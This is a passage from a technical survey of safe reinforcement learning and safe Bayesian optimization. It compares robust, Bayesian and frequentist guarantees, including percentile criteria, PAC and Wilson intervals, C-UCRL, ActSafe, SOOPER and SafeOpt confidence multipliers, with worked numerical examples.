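Petrik's group later asked whether one needs ambiguity sets at all. What a Bayesian operator wants is the policy π and the number y that solve

$$\max_{\pi,\,y}\; y \quad \text{such that} \quad \Pr_{P \sim p(\cdot \mid D)}\big[\text{return of } \pi \text{ under } P \,\ge\, y\big] \ge 1-\delta .$$

The *percentile criterion* picks the policy with the best return at a chosen low percentile of the posterior. Optimizing it is NP-hard, and *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs* presents solving a robust MDP as a practical approximation.

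Lobo, Zick and colleagues (2024), in *Percentile Criterion Optimization in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, show how poor that approximation can be with credible regions. In their example, an action leads to one of three end states with rewards of 0.25, 0.25 and −1. The posterior is Dirichlet(10, 10, 1), so the bad state has a mean probability of about 5%. At 80% confidence, the worst member of the credible region gives the bad state a probability of 18%, which certifies a value of only 0.025. The posterior probability that the bad state is at least that likely is about 2%, while 80% confidence allows a 20% risk. Lobo and colleagues report a value of 0.17 for the percentile itself (an exact calculation gives 0.15).

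Their method repeats the same update as the robust problem but replaces the minimum over an ambiguity set with a percentile. For each state and action, it calculates the expected next value under every posterior draw, sorts the results, and takes the one at the α-percentile. With α = δ/S, the resulting values are a lower bound on the percentile criterion. The method is still conservative because it bounds the value of every state when only the starting state matters, but its guarantee no longer has to hold for every value function.

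They also prove how much wider credible regions are when data are plentiful. In at least one direction, the credible region is larger than the set their method implicitly uses by a factor of at least

$$\frac{\sqrt{\chi^2_{S-1,\,1-\alpha}}}{\Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha)} ,$$

where the numerator contains a percentile of the chi-squared distribution with S − 1 degrees of freedom and the denominator is the same percentile of the standard normal. At α = 0.05, the factor is about 1.9 for 5 states and 5 for 50 states, and it grows roughly as √S. More data shrink both sets at the same rate, so the factor remains.

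Lobo and colleagues then compared the policies that each method produces. The table shows the return at the 5th percentile of a separate set of posterior draws.

| Method | RiverSwim (5 states) | Inventory (30 states) | Pest control (50 states) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentile update | 68.5 | 458 | −4,577 |
| Credible region, weighted | 67.9 | 454 | −5,408 |
| Credible region, unweighted | 67.3 | 370 | −6,013 |
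| Hoeffding region | 51.5 | 0 | −9,127 |

The weighted regions stretch in directions that affect the value less, which recovers much of the loss in the inventory problem. On RiverSwim, which has five states, the Bayesian methods hardly differ. Another method, soft-robust, beat the percentile update on inventory with a score of 461. The test draws came from the same posterior as the training draws, so the scores compare how well the methods use the posterior but don't measure what happens if it is wrong.

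### Intervals that can change their mind

All the methods so far start from a fixed log. Suilen, Parker and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes*, consider an agent that keeps collecting data and may have to produce a robust policy at any moment. Their ambiguity sets give each transition its own probability interval, such as 0.1 to 0.3. They assume the agent knows which transitions are possible but not how likely they are.

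One way to get the intervals is again Hoeffding's inequality. After N tries of an action, the interval is the estimated probability plus or minus

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta')}{2N}},$$

where δ′ is the error allowed for one transition. These are *PAC* intervals, short for "probably approximately correct". For the whole model to lie inside its intervals with probability 1 − δ, each of m unknown transitions should get δ′ = δ/m. Suilen and colleagues print a formula that divides the width of the interval by m instead. This is probably a slip, but if their experiments used it, the PAC intervals they tested were too narrow to carry the guarantee.

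Their own proposal is the *linearly updating interval*, which is Bayesian in a looser sense. Instead of a single prior it uses a range of them, with a lower and an upper prior probability for each transition and a lower and an upper *strength*. The strength is the number of imaginary observations that the prior is worth. After k occurrences in N tries, each end of the interval moves to

$$\frac{n \times (\text{old end}) + k}{n + N},$$

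where n is the upper strength if the data agree with the prior and the lower strength if they conflict with it. The conflict rule applies to the upper ends when some outcome occurs more often than its interval allows, and to the lower ends when some outcome occurs less often than its interval allows. A contradicted prior therefore counts for less than a confirmed one.

Suppose a robot driving forward may slip left or right. The prior interval for a left slip is 0.05 to 0.10, the other two intervals are wide, and the strengths are 10 and 100. In 100 tries the robot slips left 8 times, which fits the prior, so the interval narrows to between 0.065 and 0.09. If the robot had slipped left 30 times instead, with the other outcomes still inside their wide intervals, the data would conflict with only the upper end of the prior interval. The upper end would then use the strength of 10 and rise to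 (10 × 0.10 + 30)/110 = 0.28, while the lower end would use the strength of 100 and rise to (100 × 0.05 + 30)/200 = 0.175. The interval's width would roughly double, from 0.05 to about 0.11, making a robust policy more cautious. The width of a PAC interval depends only on N, so it would have narrowed in either case.

The widening does not always happen. Suppose the robot can only go forward or slip, with probability intervals of 0.90 to 0.95 and 0.05 to 0.10. If the slip rate is above its interval, the forward rate must be below its own, so the printed rule moves both ends with the weak strength. After 30 slips in 100 moves, the new interval for a slip runs from 0.277 to 0.282. This is closer to the data, but it excludes the observed rate of 0.30 and is a tenth as wide as before, even though the operator has just learned that her prior was wrong.

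### How the intervals performed

Suilen and colleagues tested the intervals on six small problems, including a slippery grid with traps, a simplified aircraft collision problem and two betting games, repeating each 100 times. They began with almost no information (intervals from 0.0001 to 0.9999 and strengths of 5 and 10). The methods they compared included plain point estimates and UCRL2, an established learning algorithm whose confidence regions they adapted to give intervals.

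Linearly updating intervals were the first to yield an optimal policy on every problem, though PAC intervals did about as well on the grid and on the Chain Problem. In the Chain Problem, an agent must pass through 30 states in a row, and each action either advances it or sends it back to the start. All three interval methods chose wrong actions there for a while. Linearly updating and PAC intervals recovered within about 100 attempts, while UCRL2 needed more than 100,000.

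Suilen and colleagues attribute UCRL2's slowness to its broader exploration, but its intervals are also extremely wide. By their formula, the margin on each side of the estimate in the Chain Problem stays above 1, too wide to rule out any value, until the agent has tried an action in the same state more than 6,000 times.

Point estimates often predicted better performance than the policy achieved. Interval methods usually predicted worse performance than it achieved, so their predictions were mostly, but not always, safe.

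In a further test, Suilen and colleagues swapped the transition probabilities of the Chain Problem after 100 to 100,000 attempts. They capped the strengths so that old data could not outweigh new data indefinitely. Only the linearly updating intervals led to the best policy both before and after the swap, and lower caps made them adapt faster. Each action in this problem has two outcomes, so by the printed rule the intervals adapted by moving quickly, not by widening. The test left out PAC intervals because Hoeffding's inequality assumes that the probabilities never change.

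### Searching with one kind of interval and certifying with another

Linearly updating intervals are fast but have no coverage guarantee. In *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments*, Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2024) warn that many methods for learning intervals give tighter results from less data but "lacking formal inclusion guarantees", so nothing ensures that the intervals contain the true model. They refer to Suilen and colleagues for a comparison of such methods and do not single out linearly updating intervals, but the description fits, since one such interval missed the slipping robot's observed rate. A robust policy built on intervals that miss the true model may still be good, but its calculated return is no longer a certified bound.

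Schnitzer and colleagues therefore use any intervals they like to find a policy, then certify it with PAC intervals calculated from separate data. If the first set of intervals is poor, the policy may be poor too, but the certificate will reveal it.

The certificate uses Wilson intervals instead of Hoeffding's inequality because they account for the small variance when a probability is near 0 or 1, which makes them narrower. For example, in a model with 1,500 unknown transitions and a total error probability of one in 10,000, if an outcome occurred 50 times in 1,000 tries, Hoeffding's inequality gives an interval from 0 to 0.143, while the Wilson formula gives 0.024 to 0.102.

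Wilson intervals are approximate, however, and splitting a small error probability over many transitions makes them depend on the far tails of the distribution, where the approximation is less reliable. If the true probability in this example were just below 0.024, an outcome this frequent would have about 30 times the allowed error probability. The Clopper–Pearson interval is exact, so it keeps the guarantee, and its range of 0.021 to 0.097 is slightly narrower than the Wilson interval.

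Their experiments also include uncertainty about the environment, which varies as the wind does for a drone. They sampled 300 environments for certification in most of their problems, collected up to a million runs in each, and calculated a lower bound on the policy's performance for each environment. The lowest of these bounds is the certified performance, and a further calculation bounds the probability that the policy will perform worse than this in a new environment.

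For the drone, the certificate guaranteed a 71.0% chance of reaching the target without a crash. The policy's true performance in the worst of the sampled environments was 71.1%, so with this much data the intervals lowered the guarantee by only 0.1 percentage points. The certified limit on the risk of falling below the guarantee in a new environment was 2.7%, at 99% confidence. In 1,000 fresh environments, the policy fell below it 0.3% of the time. Much of that gap comes from having only 300 sampled environments. Even if the policy's performance in each one were known exactly, the clean-record formula for 300 trials would give a limit of 1.5%.

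## Limiting constraint violations while the agent is still learning

The certificates discussed so far apply to a finished policy before it is deployed. A certificate for safe exploration has to cover every policy the agent tries while learning, and the agent chooses each one using the data it has already collected.

### A frequentist guarantee for every step

The algorithm of Zheng and Ratliff, constrained upper-confidence reinforcement learning (C-UCRL), takes the frequentist approach. It assumes that the agent knows the transition probabilities but has to learn the rewards and m kinds of cost, all between 0 and 1. Each cost i has a limit dᵢ, which applies to Cᵢ(π), the long-run average cost per step of policy π. Written as a formula, δ-safety requires that

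$$\Pr\big[\,C_i(\pi_t) \le d_i \ \text{ for every cost } i \text{ and every time step } t\,\big] \ge 1-\delta ,$$

where π_t is the policy in use at step t. The limit applies to the average cost a policy would have if it ran forever, so a δ-safe rover may still drive onto dangerous ground now and then.

C-UCRL achieves this by adding a margin to the average cost observed for each action in each state. After N tries of the action in that state, the margin is

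$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{2N}\,\ln\frac{S A\,(m+1)\,\pi^2\,t^3}{3\delta}} ,$$

where S and A are the numbers of states and actions and π is the number 3.14. The proof applies Hoeffding's inequality and then a series of union bounds, and the logarithm is the sum of four terms:

- ln(2/δ) is the price of one two-sided interval, for one cost of one action in one state.
- ln(SA(m+1)) extends this to every state, every action, all m costs and the reward.
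- ln t allows for every possible number of tries from 1 to t. Hoeffding's inequality needs a number fixed in advance, but the agent decides where to go partly on the basis of the costs it has seen.
- ln(π²t²/6) makes the intervals hold at all times. The proof allows an error probability of 6δ/(π²t²) at step t, and these add up to δ over an unlimited number of steps.

One of Zheng and Ratliff's test problems has three states and two actions. The agent can stay at no cost or move on at a random cost, the average cost must not exceed 0.2, and δ is 0.1. After 1,000 steps the four terms are 3.0, 2.5, 6.9 and 14.3. The agent needs about nine times as many tries as it would for a single interval of the same width, mostly because of the last two terms, which depend on time. The last term is larger than necessary because C-UCRL chooses a new policy only once per episode and could account for only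 those steps.

(In the printed algorithm, t is the step at which the episode began, although N includes tries made since then. The proof allows for numbers of tries only up to t, so t should be the current step, as in this calculation.)

A new policy has to meet the limits even with these margins added, so the agent stays on its baseline at first. In the three-state problem, the baseline policy stays put 80% of the time. Staying put never counts against the limits, but the agent has to learn this from data. It can't certify even a policy of always staying put until the margin falls below 0.2, which takes about 340 tries of staying in one state, or roughly 1,300 steps under the baseline.

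Later, the agent gradually moves away from the baseline. Episode k consists of h steps of the baseline followed by (k − 1)h steps of the new policy, so the first episode is all baseline and the tenth is one-tenth baseline. Every episode includes some baseline steps because the agent has to keep trying every action to narrow the margins. The guarantee assumes that the baseline is safe and that some policy qualifies in every episode.

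In the three-state problem, C-UCRL stayed within the cost limit throughout learning. Zheng and Ratliff compared it with a version of UCRL2 that maximizes the reward minus λ times the cost. This version exceeded the limit with λ = 1.9 and learned to stay in one state forever with λ = 2.1. Zheng and Ratliff expect C-UCRL to need much more data than methods that ignore safety during learning.

### A Bayesian filter on actions

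Mitta, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2023), in *Safeguarded Progress in Reinforcement Learning*, reverse what the agent knows. Their agent can see which nearby states are unsafe but has to learn the transition probabilities. Before each action, it goes through five steps:

1. For each action in each state, it keeps a Dirichlet posterior for the transition probabilities and updates it after every transition.
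2. It calculates the expected risk of each available action, which is the probability of entering an unsafe state within m steps if it takes that action and then whichever actions look safest. It works backwards from the unsafe states, which have a risk of 1, and uses the mean transition probabilities.
3. It estimates how uncertain that risk is. The risk is a polynomial in the unknown transition probabilities, and replacing the polynomial with its tangent at the mean gives an approximate variance, V.
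4. It turns the expected risk ρ̄ and the variance into a limit at confidence C, using Cantelli's inequality, which holds for any distribution with a given mean and variance:

$$\Pr\Big[\rho \le \bar\rho + \sqrt{\tfrac{V\,C}{1-C}}\,\Big] \ge C .$$

5. It discards every action whose limit exceeds a maximum acceptable risk. An ordinary reward-seeking learner (Q-learning, which estimates the long-run reward of each action) then chooses among the rest. If no action passes, the agent takes the one with the lowest expected risk, however high that is.

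A Bayesian bound can also rest on a loose inequality. Suppose the agent's belief about an action corresponds to 100 earlier tries, one of which led to an unsafe state. The expected risk of the next step is 1%, with a standard deviation of about 1%. At 95% confidence, Cantelli's inequality gives an upper limit of 5.3%, while the exact 95% point of the same belief is 3.0%.

### What the theorem leaves out

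Cantelli's inequality is exact only if the mean and variance used in it are exact. They are exact for the risk of a single step, because that risk is a plain sum of probabilities. Over several steps, the tangent omits some terms. If the agent cannot take the same action in the same state twice within the m steps, those terms can only increase the variance, so the limit may be too low, especially when there is little data.

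Mitta and colleagues prove that the error in the estimated risk, divided by its estimated standard deviation, approaches a standard normal distribution if the agent tries every reachable action infinitely often. The theorem doesn't cover the first few tries, when exploration is most dangerous. The filter is also meant to stop the agent from trying some actions, so the theorem's condition generally won't hold when the filter works.

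No theorem covers the way the algorithm lowers the required confidence C, either. C falls towards zero as the agent revisits a state, so that the agent can try actions it is less sure of. At C = 0 there is no margin, and an action is allowed if its expected risk is within the maximum. That maximum also applies to each decision separately, not to the whole journey. If every step carried a 1% risk, an agent would fail on about 20% of 22-step journeys.

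### Crossing a slippery bridge

The main experiment uses a 20-by-20 grid in which the agent must cross a narrow bridge between unsafe states. The agent moves in the intended direction 96% of the time and otherwise slips in another direction at random. The shortest crossing takes 22 steps, and the agent looks two steps ahead.

Mitta and colleagues tried three priors. The uninformative prior sets every Dirichlet parameter to 1. The weak prior uses 12 for the intended direction and 1 for each of the others. The strong prior uses 96 and 1, so its mean equals the true transition probabilities. The table gives averages over ten agents with five actions each. In the remaining episodes, the agent ran out of time.

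| Prior | Maximum risk | Episodes | Successful crossings | Failures | Failures per 100 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uninformative | 0.33 | 500 | 404.3 | 54.2 | 10.8 |
| Uninformative | 0.01 | 1,500 | 506.0 | 417.9 | 27.9 |
| Weak | 0.33 | 500 | 424.3 | 32.1 | 6.4 |
| Weak | 0.01 | 500 | 384.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Strong | 0.01 | 500 | 407.4 | 14.4 | 2.9 |
| Strong | 0.0033 | 500 | 421.3 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
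| Q-learning with a penalty, no filter | none | 1,500 | 414.6 | 990.5 | 66.0 |

The filter also sped up learning in most cases. Agents with a filter usually came close to the best route within 150 to 300 episodes. Plain Q-learning took 300 to 1,500 episodes and came that close only about half the time. Plain Q-learning failed so often at the start that it rarely reached the bridge.

The exception was the uninformative prior with a 1% limit, which produced more failures than the same prior with a 33% limit. Near an unsafe state, this agent estimates that every action is too risky and, with no data to rank them, picks one at random. If nothing bad happens, that action then has the lowest estimated risk, so the agent picks it on every later visit. In one run, it spent much of its time standing still in one square until it slipped off.

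At the same 1% limit, the accurate prior led to almost 30 times as many failures as the weak one. The weak prior put the chance of slipping in a particular direction at 6.25%, when it is really 1%, so the agent kept an extra square away from danger, while the accurate prior let it walk along the edge. The weak prior's low failure count therefore came partly from overestimating the risk. All three priors were either correct or too pessimistic about slipping, so the experiment does not show what happens when a prior underestimates the chance of slipping.

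Pessimism led to few crossings when Mitta and colleagues added diagonal moves. With the weak prior and a 1% limit, the agent failed 14.5 times and crossed only 17.6 times in 500 episodes. They also tested a small Pacman game, with one agent per setting and an uninformative prior. The agent lost 77 games before its overall success rate passed 75% when it looked two steps ahead, and 68 when it looked three steps ahead. Plain Q-learning lost all 1,500 of its games.

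Plain Q-learning is a weak baseline for a safety method, and the experiments include no frequentist method for comparison. They show that a filter built on Bayesian beliefs can prevent many failures, but they don't measure how much tighter its limits are than valid confidence bounds would be.

### Counting unsafe episodes on average over the prior

A different Bayesian approach allows some unsafe episodes but bounds their expected number. *Performance and safety of Bayesian model predictive control* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2020) builds on a standard industrial method in which the controller uses a model to plan a sequence of inputs, applies the first one, and plans again. Before each learning episode, the controller draws one set of model parameters from the posterior and plans as if they were true. When the posterior is wide, the draws and the resulting behaviour vary a lot, which produces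 informative data. The planner also sets a margin from each constraint and penalises plans that enter that margin.

The penalty links safety to *regret*, the reward lost compared with a controller that knows the true parameters. If that controller stays out of the margin on average, and the penalty is large enough, every unsafe episode adds at least a fixed amount c to the regret. The number of unsafe episodes out of N is then at most CR(N)/c, rounded up, where CR(N) is the expected total regret over the N episodes. For linear systems with suitable rewards, CR(N) grows roughly as √N, so the proportion of unsafe episodes shrinks roughly as 1/√N.

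The expectation in CR(N) is also an average over the prior, so, like average coverage, it gives little assurance about the machine at hand. Suppose 95 machines in 100 never have an unsafe episode during learning and the other five have 100 each. The expected number is five per machine, although every machine has either none or 100. An expectation of five, by itself, guarantees only a limit of about 100 unsafe episodes with 95% probability, and that probability also refers to machines drawn from the prior.

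We also can't tell from the bound when the unsafe episodes will occur, and they tend to come early. Wabersich and Zeilinger simulated a drone that has to learn its own dynamics and the winds at different altitudes while staying above a minimum height and within range. Over 100 experiments, their method violated the constraints more in the first episodes than a controller that used the posterior mean. It did better later because of what it had learned by exploring, while the other controller's regret kept growing. In a second simulation, of 100 linked cooling units, both controllers stayed within the temperature limits throughout, and their method had almost 50% less regret.

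### Deep methods and the calibrated model

Neither a table of states nor a model with a few unknown parameters is enough for a robot that learns from camera images. Two recent algorithms for harder tasks, ActSafe and SOOPER, come with proofs that hold during learning, provided that the agent's model of the world is *calibrated*. As, Sukhija and colleagues (2024), in *ACTSAFE*, define this as

$$\Pr\Big[\,|f_j(z)-\mu_{n,j}(z)| \le \beta_n\,\sigma_{n,j}(z)\ \text{ for all } n,\, z,\, j\,\Big] \ge 1-\delta .$$

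Here f is the true function that gives the next state apart from random noise, z is any combination of state and action, and j picks out one component of the next state, such as a position or a speed. After n episodes, μ is the model's prediction and σ is its estimate of its own uncertainty. The multiplier β sets how many σ's wide the band around the prediction must be, and the next section explains how to calculate it.

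The bands have to contain the true f at every input, including those the agent has never visited, and after every episode. If they do, the agent can stay safe by the same worst-case argument as with ambiguity sets, using only policies whose expected cost is within the limit for the worst f inside the bands. As and colleagues prove that if the agent also starts with at least one policy known to be safe, the true expected cost stays within the limit in all episodes with probability at least 1 − δ. They show that a Gaussian process can supply calibrated bands if f is smooth enough, with a bounded RKHS norm. The guarantee is frequentist because f is fixed, although the bands come from a Bayesian model.

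ActSafe first spends a number of episodes trying the safe policies whose outcomes it is most uncertain about. This narrows the uncertainty bands, so more policies qualify as safe. It pursues the reward only afterwards.

SOOPER, which Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, propose, starts from a cautious backup policy, trained on old data or in a simulator. At each step t it considers an action a and checks whether

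$$\sum_{\tau<t}\gamma^\tau c_\tau \;+\; \gamma^t\,Q(s_t,a) \;<\; d ,$$

where the sum is the discounted cost so far, Q is a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking the action and then following the backup policy, and d is the limit. If the check fails, the backup policy takes over. Wendl and colleagues prove that this keeps every episode within the limit with probability 1 − δ, again for a calibrated model. They also assume that the backup policy is safe for every f that was plausible at the start.

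Searching for the worst f is impractical, so the proof adds a penalty to the cost of each step, proportional to the model's uncertainty. This penalty can be huge. With a discount factor of 0.99, nine state components, β = 2, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, and costs and kernel values of at most 1, the paper's formula gives a penalty of 7,920 times the uncertainty. An uncertainty of 0.001, one hundredth of the noise, would then add 7.9 to the cost of a step whose true cost is at most 1. An agent with that penalty would leave almost everything to the backup policy until its model was extremely precise.

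In the harder tasks, neural networks replace the Gaussian process. For control from images, As and colleagues train several networks on the same data and treat their disagreement as the uncertainty. The set of plausible worlds contains only those few networks. The safety argument needs the true dynamics to be in the set, and there is no reason to think any of the networks matches them exactly. If all the networks make the same mistake, they agree, and the estimated uncertainty is small. Both papers mention that one can recalibrate a neural network after training by adjusting its uncertainty estimates to match its errors on data it was not trained on. Recalibration helps on average for data like those already collected, but the theorem needs the uncertainty bands to hold in places the agent has not yet visited.

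As and colleagues also give the agent a warm-up of 200,000 steps in which they do not penalize unsafe behaviour, because a network with random initial weights cannot yet predict what is unsafe. The warm-up makes up less than 5% of the data the agent collects in total, and they compare it to a supervised period in a controlled setting. A physical robot would need some other safeguard during those steps.

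With Gaussian processes, ActSafe incurred no safety costs in ten episodes of exploration on two small tasks, swinging up a pendulum and balancing a pole on a cart. A version that planned with the mean prediction and ignored the uncertainty violated the constraints. ActSafe's caution lowered its final reward. On the image-based tasks, after the warm-up, ActSafe violated the constraints much less than the methods As and colleagues compared it with, though one of these, LAMBDA, earned slightly more reward. In three further tasks where the agent gets no reward until it reaches its goal, ActSafe exceeded the cost limit once. Wendl and colleagues report that SOOPER, with neural networks as its model, was safer and better at its tasks than competing methods in two sets of simulated benchmarks. They also tested it on real hardware.

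## Bounding an unknown safety function when tuning a robot

The multiplier β sets the width of the uncertainty bands in ActSafe and SOOPER. It also determines what counts as safe in a simpler task, tuning a controller. Suppose a drone's controller has a few adjustable settings, such as how hard it corrects a tilt. An engineer wants the settings that perform best, but each test is a real flight, and some settings would crash the drone.

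Let f(x) be the drone's true performance with setting x. The engineer sees only noisy measurements of f at the settings she has tried. A setting is safe if f(x) is at least a threshold h, and she wants the search to avoid every unsafe setting with probability at least 1 − δ. *Bayesian optimization* is a family of methods for seeking the maximum of such a function with few measurements, using a statistical model to choose each one. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler, Menn and colleagues, 2024) lists uses of the safe versions in controller tuning, robot learning and automated deep brain stimulation, where an unsafe setting can harm a patient.

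### From a few tests to a band

The usual model is a *Gaussian process*, a prior over functions under which the values at any group of settings have a joint normal distribution. A *kernel* k(x, x′) gives the covariance between the values at two settings. A common choice is the squared exponential kernel,

$$k(x,x') = \exp\!\Big(-\frac{(x-x')^2}{2\ell^2}\Big),$$

where ℓ is the *length scale*. Settings much closer together than ℓ should perform almost equally, and settings several length scales apart tell us nothing about each other.

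After t measurements, Bayes' rule gives a normal posterior for f(x), with mean and variance

$$\mu(x) = \mathbf k(x)^{\!\top}(\mathbf K+\lambda \mathbf I)^{-1}\mathbf y, \qquad \sigma^2(x) = k(x,x)-\mathbf k(x)^{\!\top}(\mathbf K+\lambda \mathbf I)^{-1}\mathbf k(x).$$

Here **y** lists the measurements, **K** contains the kernel values between the tested settings, **k**(x) contains those between x and the tested settings, and λ is the noise variance assumed in the model. The measured values affect the mean but not the standard deviation σ, which depends on which settings the engineer has tested.

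Suppose she has one measurement, a performance of 2, and λ is 0.01. Half a length scale away, the formulas predict 1.75 with a standard deviation of 0.48. Two length scales away, they predict 0.27 with a standard deviation of 0.99, which is close to the prior.

SafeOpt, which Sui, Gotovos and colleagues introduced in 2015, turns these predictions into a search. It starts from at least one setting that the engineer already knows to be safe, and then repeats four steps:

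1. For every setting, compute a lower limit μ − βσ and an upper limit μ + βσ, keeping the tightest limits found so far.
2. Add to the safe set every setting that the lower limits certify. The original algorithm also uses a known limit L on the slope of f, so it certifies x′ if some safe setting x has a lower limit of at least h plus L times the distance to x′. A variant popular in robotics does without L and simply requires the lower limit at x′ to be at least h.
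3. Within the safe set, mark the settings that might be the best and those that might enlarge the safe set if their results turn out well.
4. Test the marked setting with the widest band.

If the band contains f at every setting and every step, the search cannot try anything unsafe. Increasing β makes the band less likely to miss f, but too large a β leaves the search little room to move. After the single measurement of 2, with a threshold of 0 and the variant without L, the engineer can move 0.82 length scales from the setting she tested if β = 2, 0.31 if β = 6, and only 0.07 if β = 16.

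### The multiplier if the prior is right

A Bayesian assumes that f really is a random draw from the Gaussian process. The posterior at any one setting is then normal, and f(x) lies more than c standard deviations from the mean with probability at most exp(−c²/2). To cover M settings at every step, we divide the permitted error δ among them, giving step t a share of 6δ/(π²t²), as Zheng and Ratliff did for their cost margins. Solving for c gives

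$$\beta_t = \sqrt{2\ln\frac{M\pi^2t^2}{6\delta}} .$$

This is the Bayesian multiplier from Srinivas, Krause and colleagues (2010), *Gaussian process optimization in the bandit setting*, where β denotes its square, as it does in several later papers. The multiplier needs no correction for how the search picks its settings, because the posterior conditions on the data regardless of why they were collected.

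A real controller setting can take any value in a range, so M would be infinite. Lederer, Umlauft and Hirche (2021), in *Uniform Error and Posterior Variance Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression*, handle this with an imaginary grid. For a single data set, their band extends √(2 ln(M/δ)) standard deviations on each side of the prediction, where M is now the number of grid points, plus a term for how much f and the prediction can change between neighbouring points. A finer grid shrinks this extra term and increases the multiplier on the standard deviation only slowly. With δ = 0.01, going from a thousand points to a million raises the multiplier from 4.8 to 6.1.

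### The multiplier if the function is fixed

A frequentist treats f as fixed, but can still use the Gaussian process formulas to smooth the data without assuming that f was drawn from a Gaussian process. The prediction then has two sources of error. Smoothing pulls it towards zero by an amount that depends on how rough and how large f is, and noise shifts it at random.

The *RKHS norm* of f, ‖f‖, measures its roughness and size relative to the kernel. ("RKHS" stands for reproducing kernel Hilbert space, the set of functions for which this norm is finite.) For a function built from kernel-shaped bumps of heights αᵢ centred at xᵢ,

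$$\|f\|^2 = \sum_i\sum_j \alpha_i\alpha_j\,k(x_i,x_j).$$

The smoothing error at x is at most ‖f‖σ(x), where ‖f‖ is the norm of the safety function f, so the engineer needs an upper limit B on that norm. For example, if f consists of two bumps of heights 3 and 4 that are far apart, its norm is 5. The frequentist multipliers differ mainly in how they bound the noise.

Srinivas and colleagues gave the one that the original SafeOpt used:

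$$\beta_t = \sqrt{2B^2+300\,\gamma_t\ln^3(t/\delta)} .$$

The *maximum information gain* γ_t is the largest value that ½ ln det(**I** + **K**/λ) can take for any t settings. It measures how much t tests could reveal about f. Chowdhury and Gopalan (2017), in *On Kernelized Multi-armed Bandits*, removed the large constant:

$$\beta_t = B+R\sqrt{2\,(\gamma_{t-1}+1+\ln(1/\delta))},$$

where R limits the size of the noise. Their proof requires the model to assume a noise variance λ of at least 1, however small the real noise is. The maximum information gain is also awkward to calculate, so Fiedler and colleagues recommend a formula that uses only the settings tested so far:

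$$\beta_t = B+\frac{R}{\sqrt\lambda}\sqrt{\ln\det(\mathbf I+\mathbf K/\lambda)+2\ln(1/\delta)} .$$

They trace it to a doctoral thesis by Abbasi-Yadkori that machine-learning researchers have seldom used. (Their main statement of the formula counts the determinant term twice, but the calculation that follows it does not, and neither does the version here.)

### One set of numbers

Suppose the engineer has 1,000 possible settings and has made 20 test flights, four at each of five settings so far apart that the kernel treats them as unrelated. The noise is at most 0.1 in either direction, the norm limit is 10, and δ is 0.01. The Bayesian formula assumes normal noise, for which we use a standard deviation of 0.1. The table shows the resulting band at one of the five tested settings.

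| Band | Multiplier β | Standard deviation σ | Width on each side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common shortcut | 2 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Bayesian, all settings and times | 6.0 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| Frequentist, computable formula | 16.3 | 0.05 | 0.81 |
| Frequentist, Chowdhury and Gopalan | 10.5 | 0.45 | 4.7 |
| Frequentist, Srinivas and colleagues | over 1,400 | 0.05 | over 70 |

Chowdhury and Gopalan's formula gives a smaller multiplier than the computable formula, but its band is almost six times as wide because the assumed noise variance of 1 makes σ larger. Multipliers can therefore be compared only between models with the same λ. The band from Srinivas and colleagues' frequentist formula is useless here, because under this kernel a function with a norm of 10 always stays between −10 and 10 anyway.

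The computable multiplier of 16.3 is the sum of 10 for the norm limit and 6.3 for the noise. The noise part is about as large as the entire Bayesian multiplier, so almost all of the remaining gap comes from treating f as the worst function whose norm is at most 10 instead of as a typical draw from the prior.

These assumptions describe different functions. Lederer and colleagues point out that functions with a finite RKHS norm have probability zero under the Gaussian process prior, because random draws are rougher. On a grid of 1,000 settings, every function has a finite norm, but a typical draw's norm is about √1,000, or 32. A frequentist would need a multiplier of about 38 to cover such draws, while the Bayesian uses 6. However, the Bayesian has no guarantee for any particular smooth function, even one whose norm is well below the frequentist's limit.

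### What happens with β = 2

Practitioners have mostly used shortcuts instead of either kind of formula. Fiedler and colleagues cite published work that sets β to 2, 3 or 4, and say that every SafeOpt implementation they know of relies on a shortcut like this. The safety theorem doesn't apply to these shortcuts, although users have reported good results.

To see how often the shortcut fails, they generated 100 random functions on the interval from −2 to 2, each with a norm of 10. For each function, they drew 10,000 data sets of 100 noisy measurements and checked whether the band with β = 2 contained the function over the whole interval. The model used the correct kernel and length scale. The band failed for an average of 2,727 of 10,000 data sets per function, with a standard deviation of 3,882.

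A spread that large means the band almost always failed for some functions and rarely for others. This is partly because the measurements all came from between 0 and 1, while the check covered the whole interval. With a length scale of about 0.14, the band returns to its prior width of roughly ±2 a short distance beyond the data. Any function that rises above 2 in the unmeasured part therefore leaves the band, regardless of the measurements.

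A band can fail where the search never visits, so they also ran SafeOpt. With β = 2, it tried an unsafe setting in an average of 3.95% of runs across 100 functions, and in 2,862 of 10,000 runs (28.6%) on the worst function. The table gives the full comparison, in which the true norm was always 10. Performance is on a scale where 0% is the safety threshold and 100% is the function's best value.

| Method | Runs that never got started | Runs with a violation, average | Runs with a violation, worst function | Final performance |
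|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, β = 2 | 1.9% | 3.95% | 28.6% | 88.8% |
| SafeOpt, valid formula, B = 2.5 | 3.2% | 0.86% | 13.4% | 88.8% |
| SafeOpt, valid formula, B = 10 | 30.4% | 0% | 0% | 82.5% |
| SafeOpt, valid formula, B = 20 | 68.3% | 0% | 0% | 76.7% |
| LoSBO | 0.02% | 0% | 0% | 90.9% |

The experiments don't refute a Bayesian band that covers all settings and times, because they didn't include one. For a function drawn from the prior, β = 2 gives about 95% confidence at one setting and one moment. In the example above, covering 1,000 settings over 20 flights takes a multiplier of 6. The test functions also came from a frequentist recipe with a fixed norm, not from the prior. The experiments do show that the shortcut, which many papers present under the name of a frequentist theorem, gives neither a Bayesian nor a frequentist guarantee.

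With the correct norm, SafeOpt had no violations in 10,000 runs on each function. By the rule of three, the violation rate for each function is below 0.03%, although δ allowed 1%. Some of that caution is unavoidable, because a confidence band can fail to contain the function without causing a violation, but the caution also kept nearly a third of the runs from getting started.

### The norm that engineers cannot look up

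Both kinds of band depend on prior knowledge. The Bayesian has to choose a prior that could plausibly have produced f, and the frequentist has to choose a kernel and a limit on the norm. The frequentist's choice is harder to make, though it sounds weaker because she doesn't have to say which functions are more likely.

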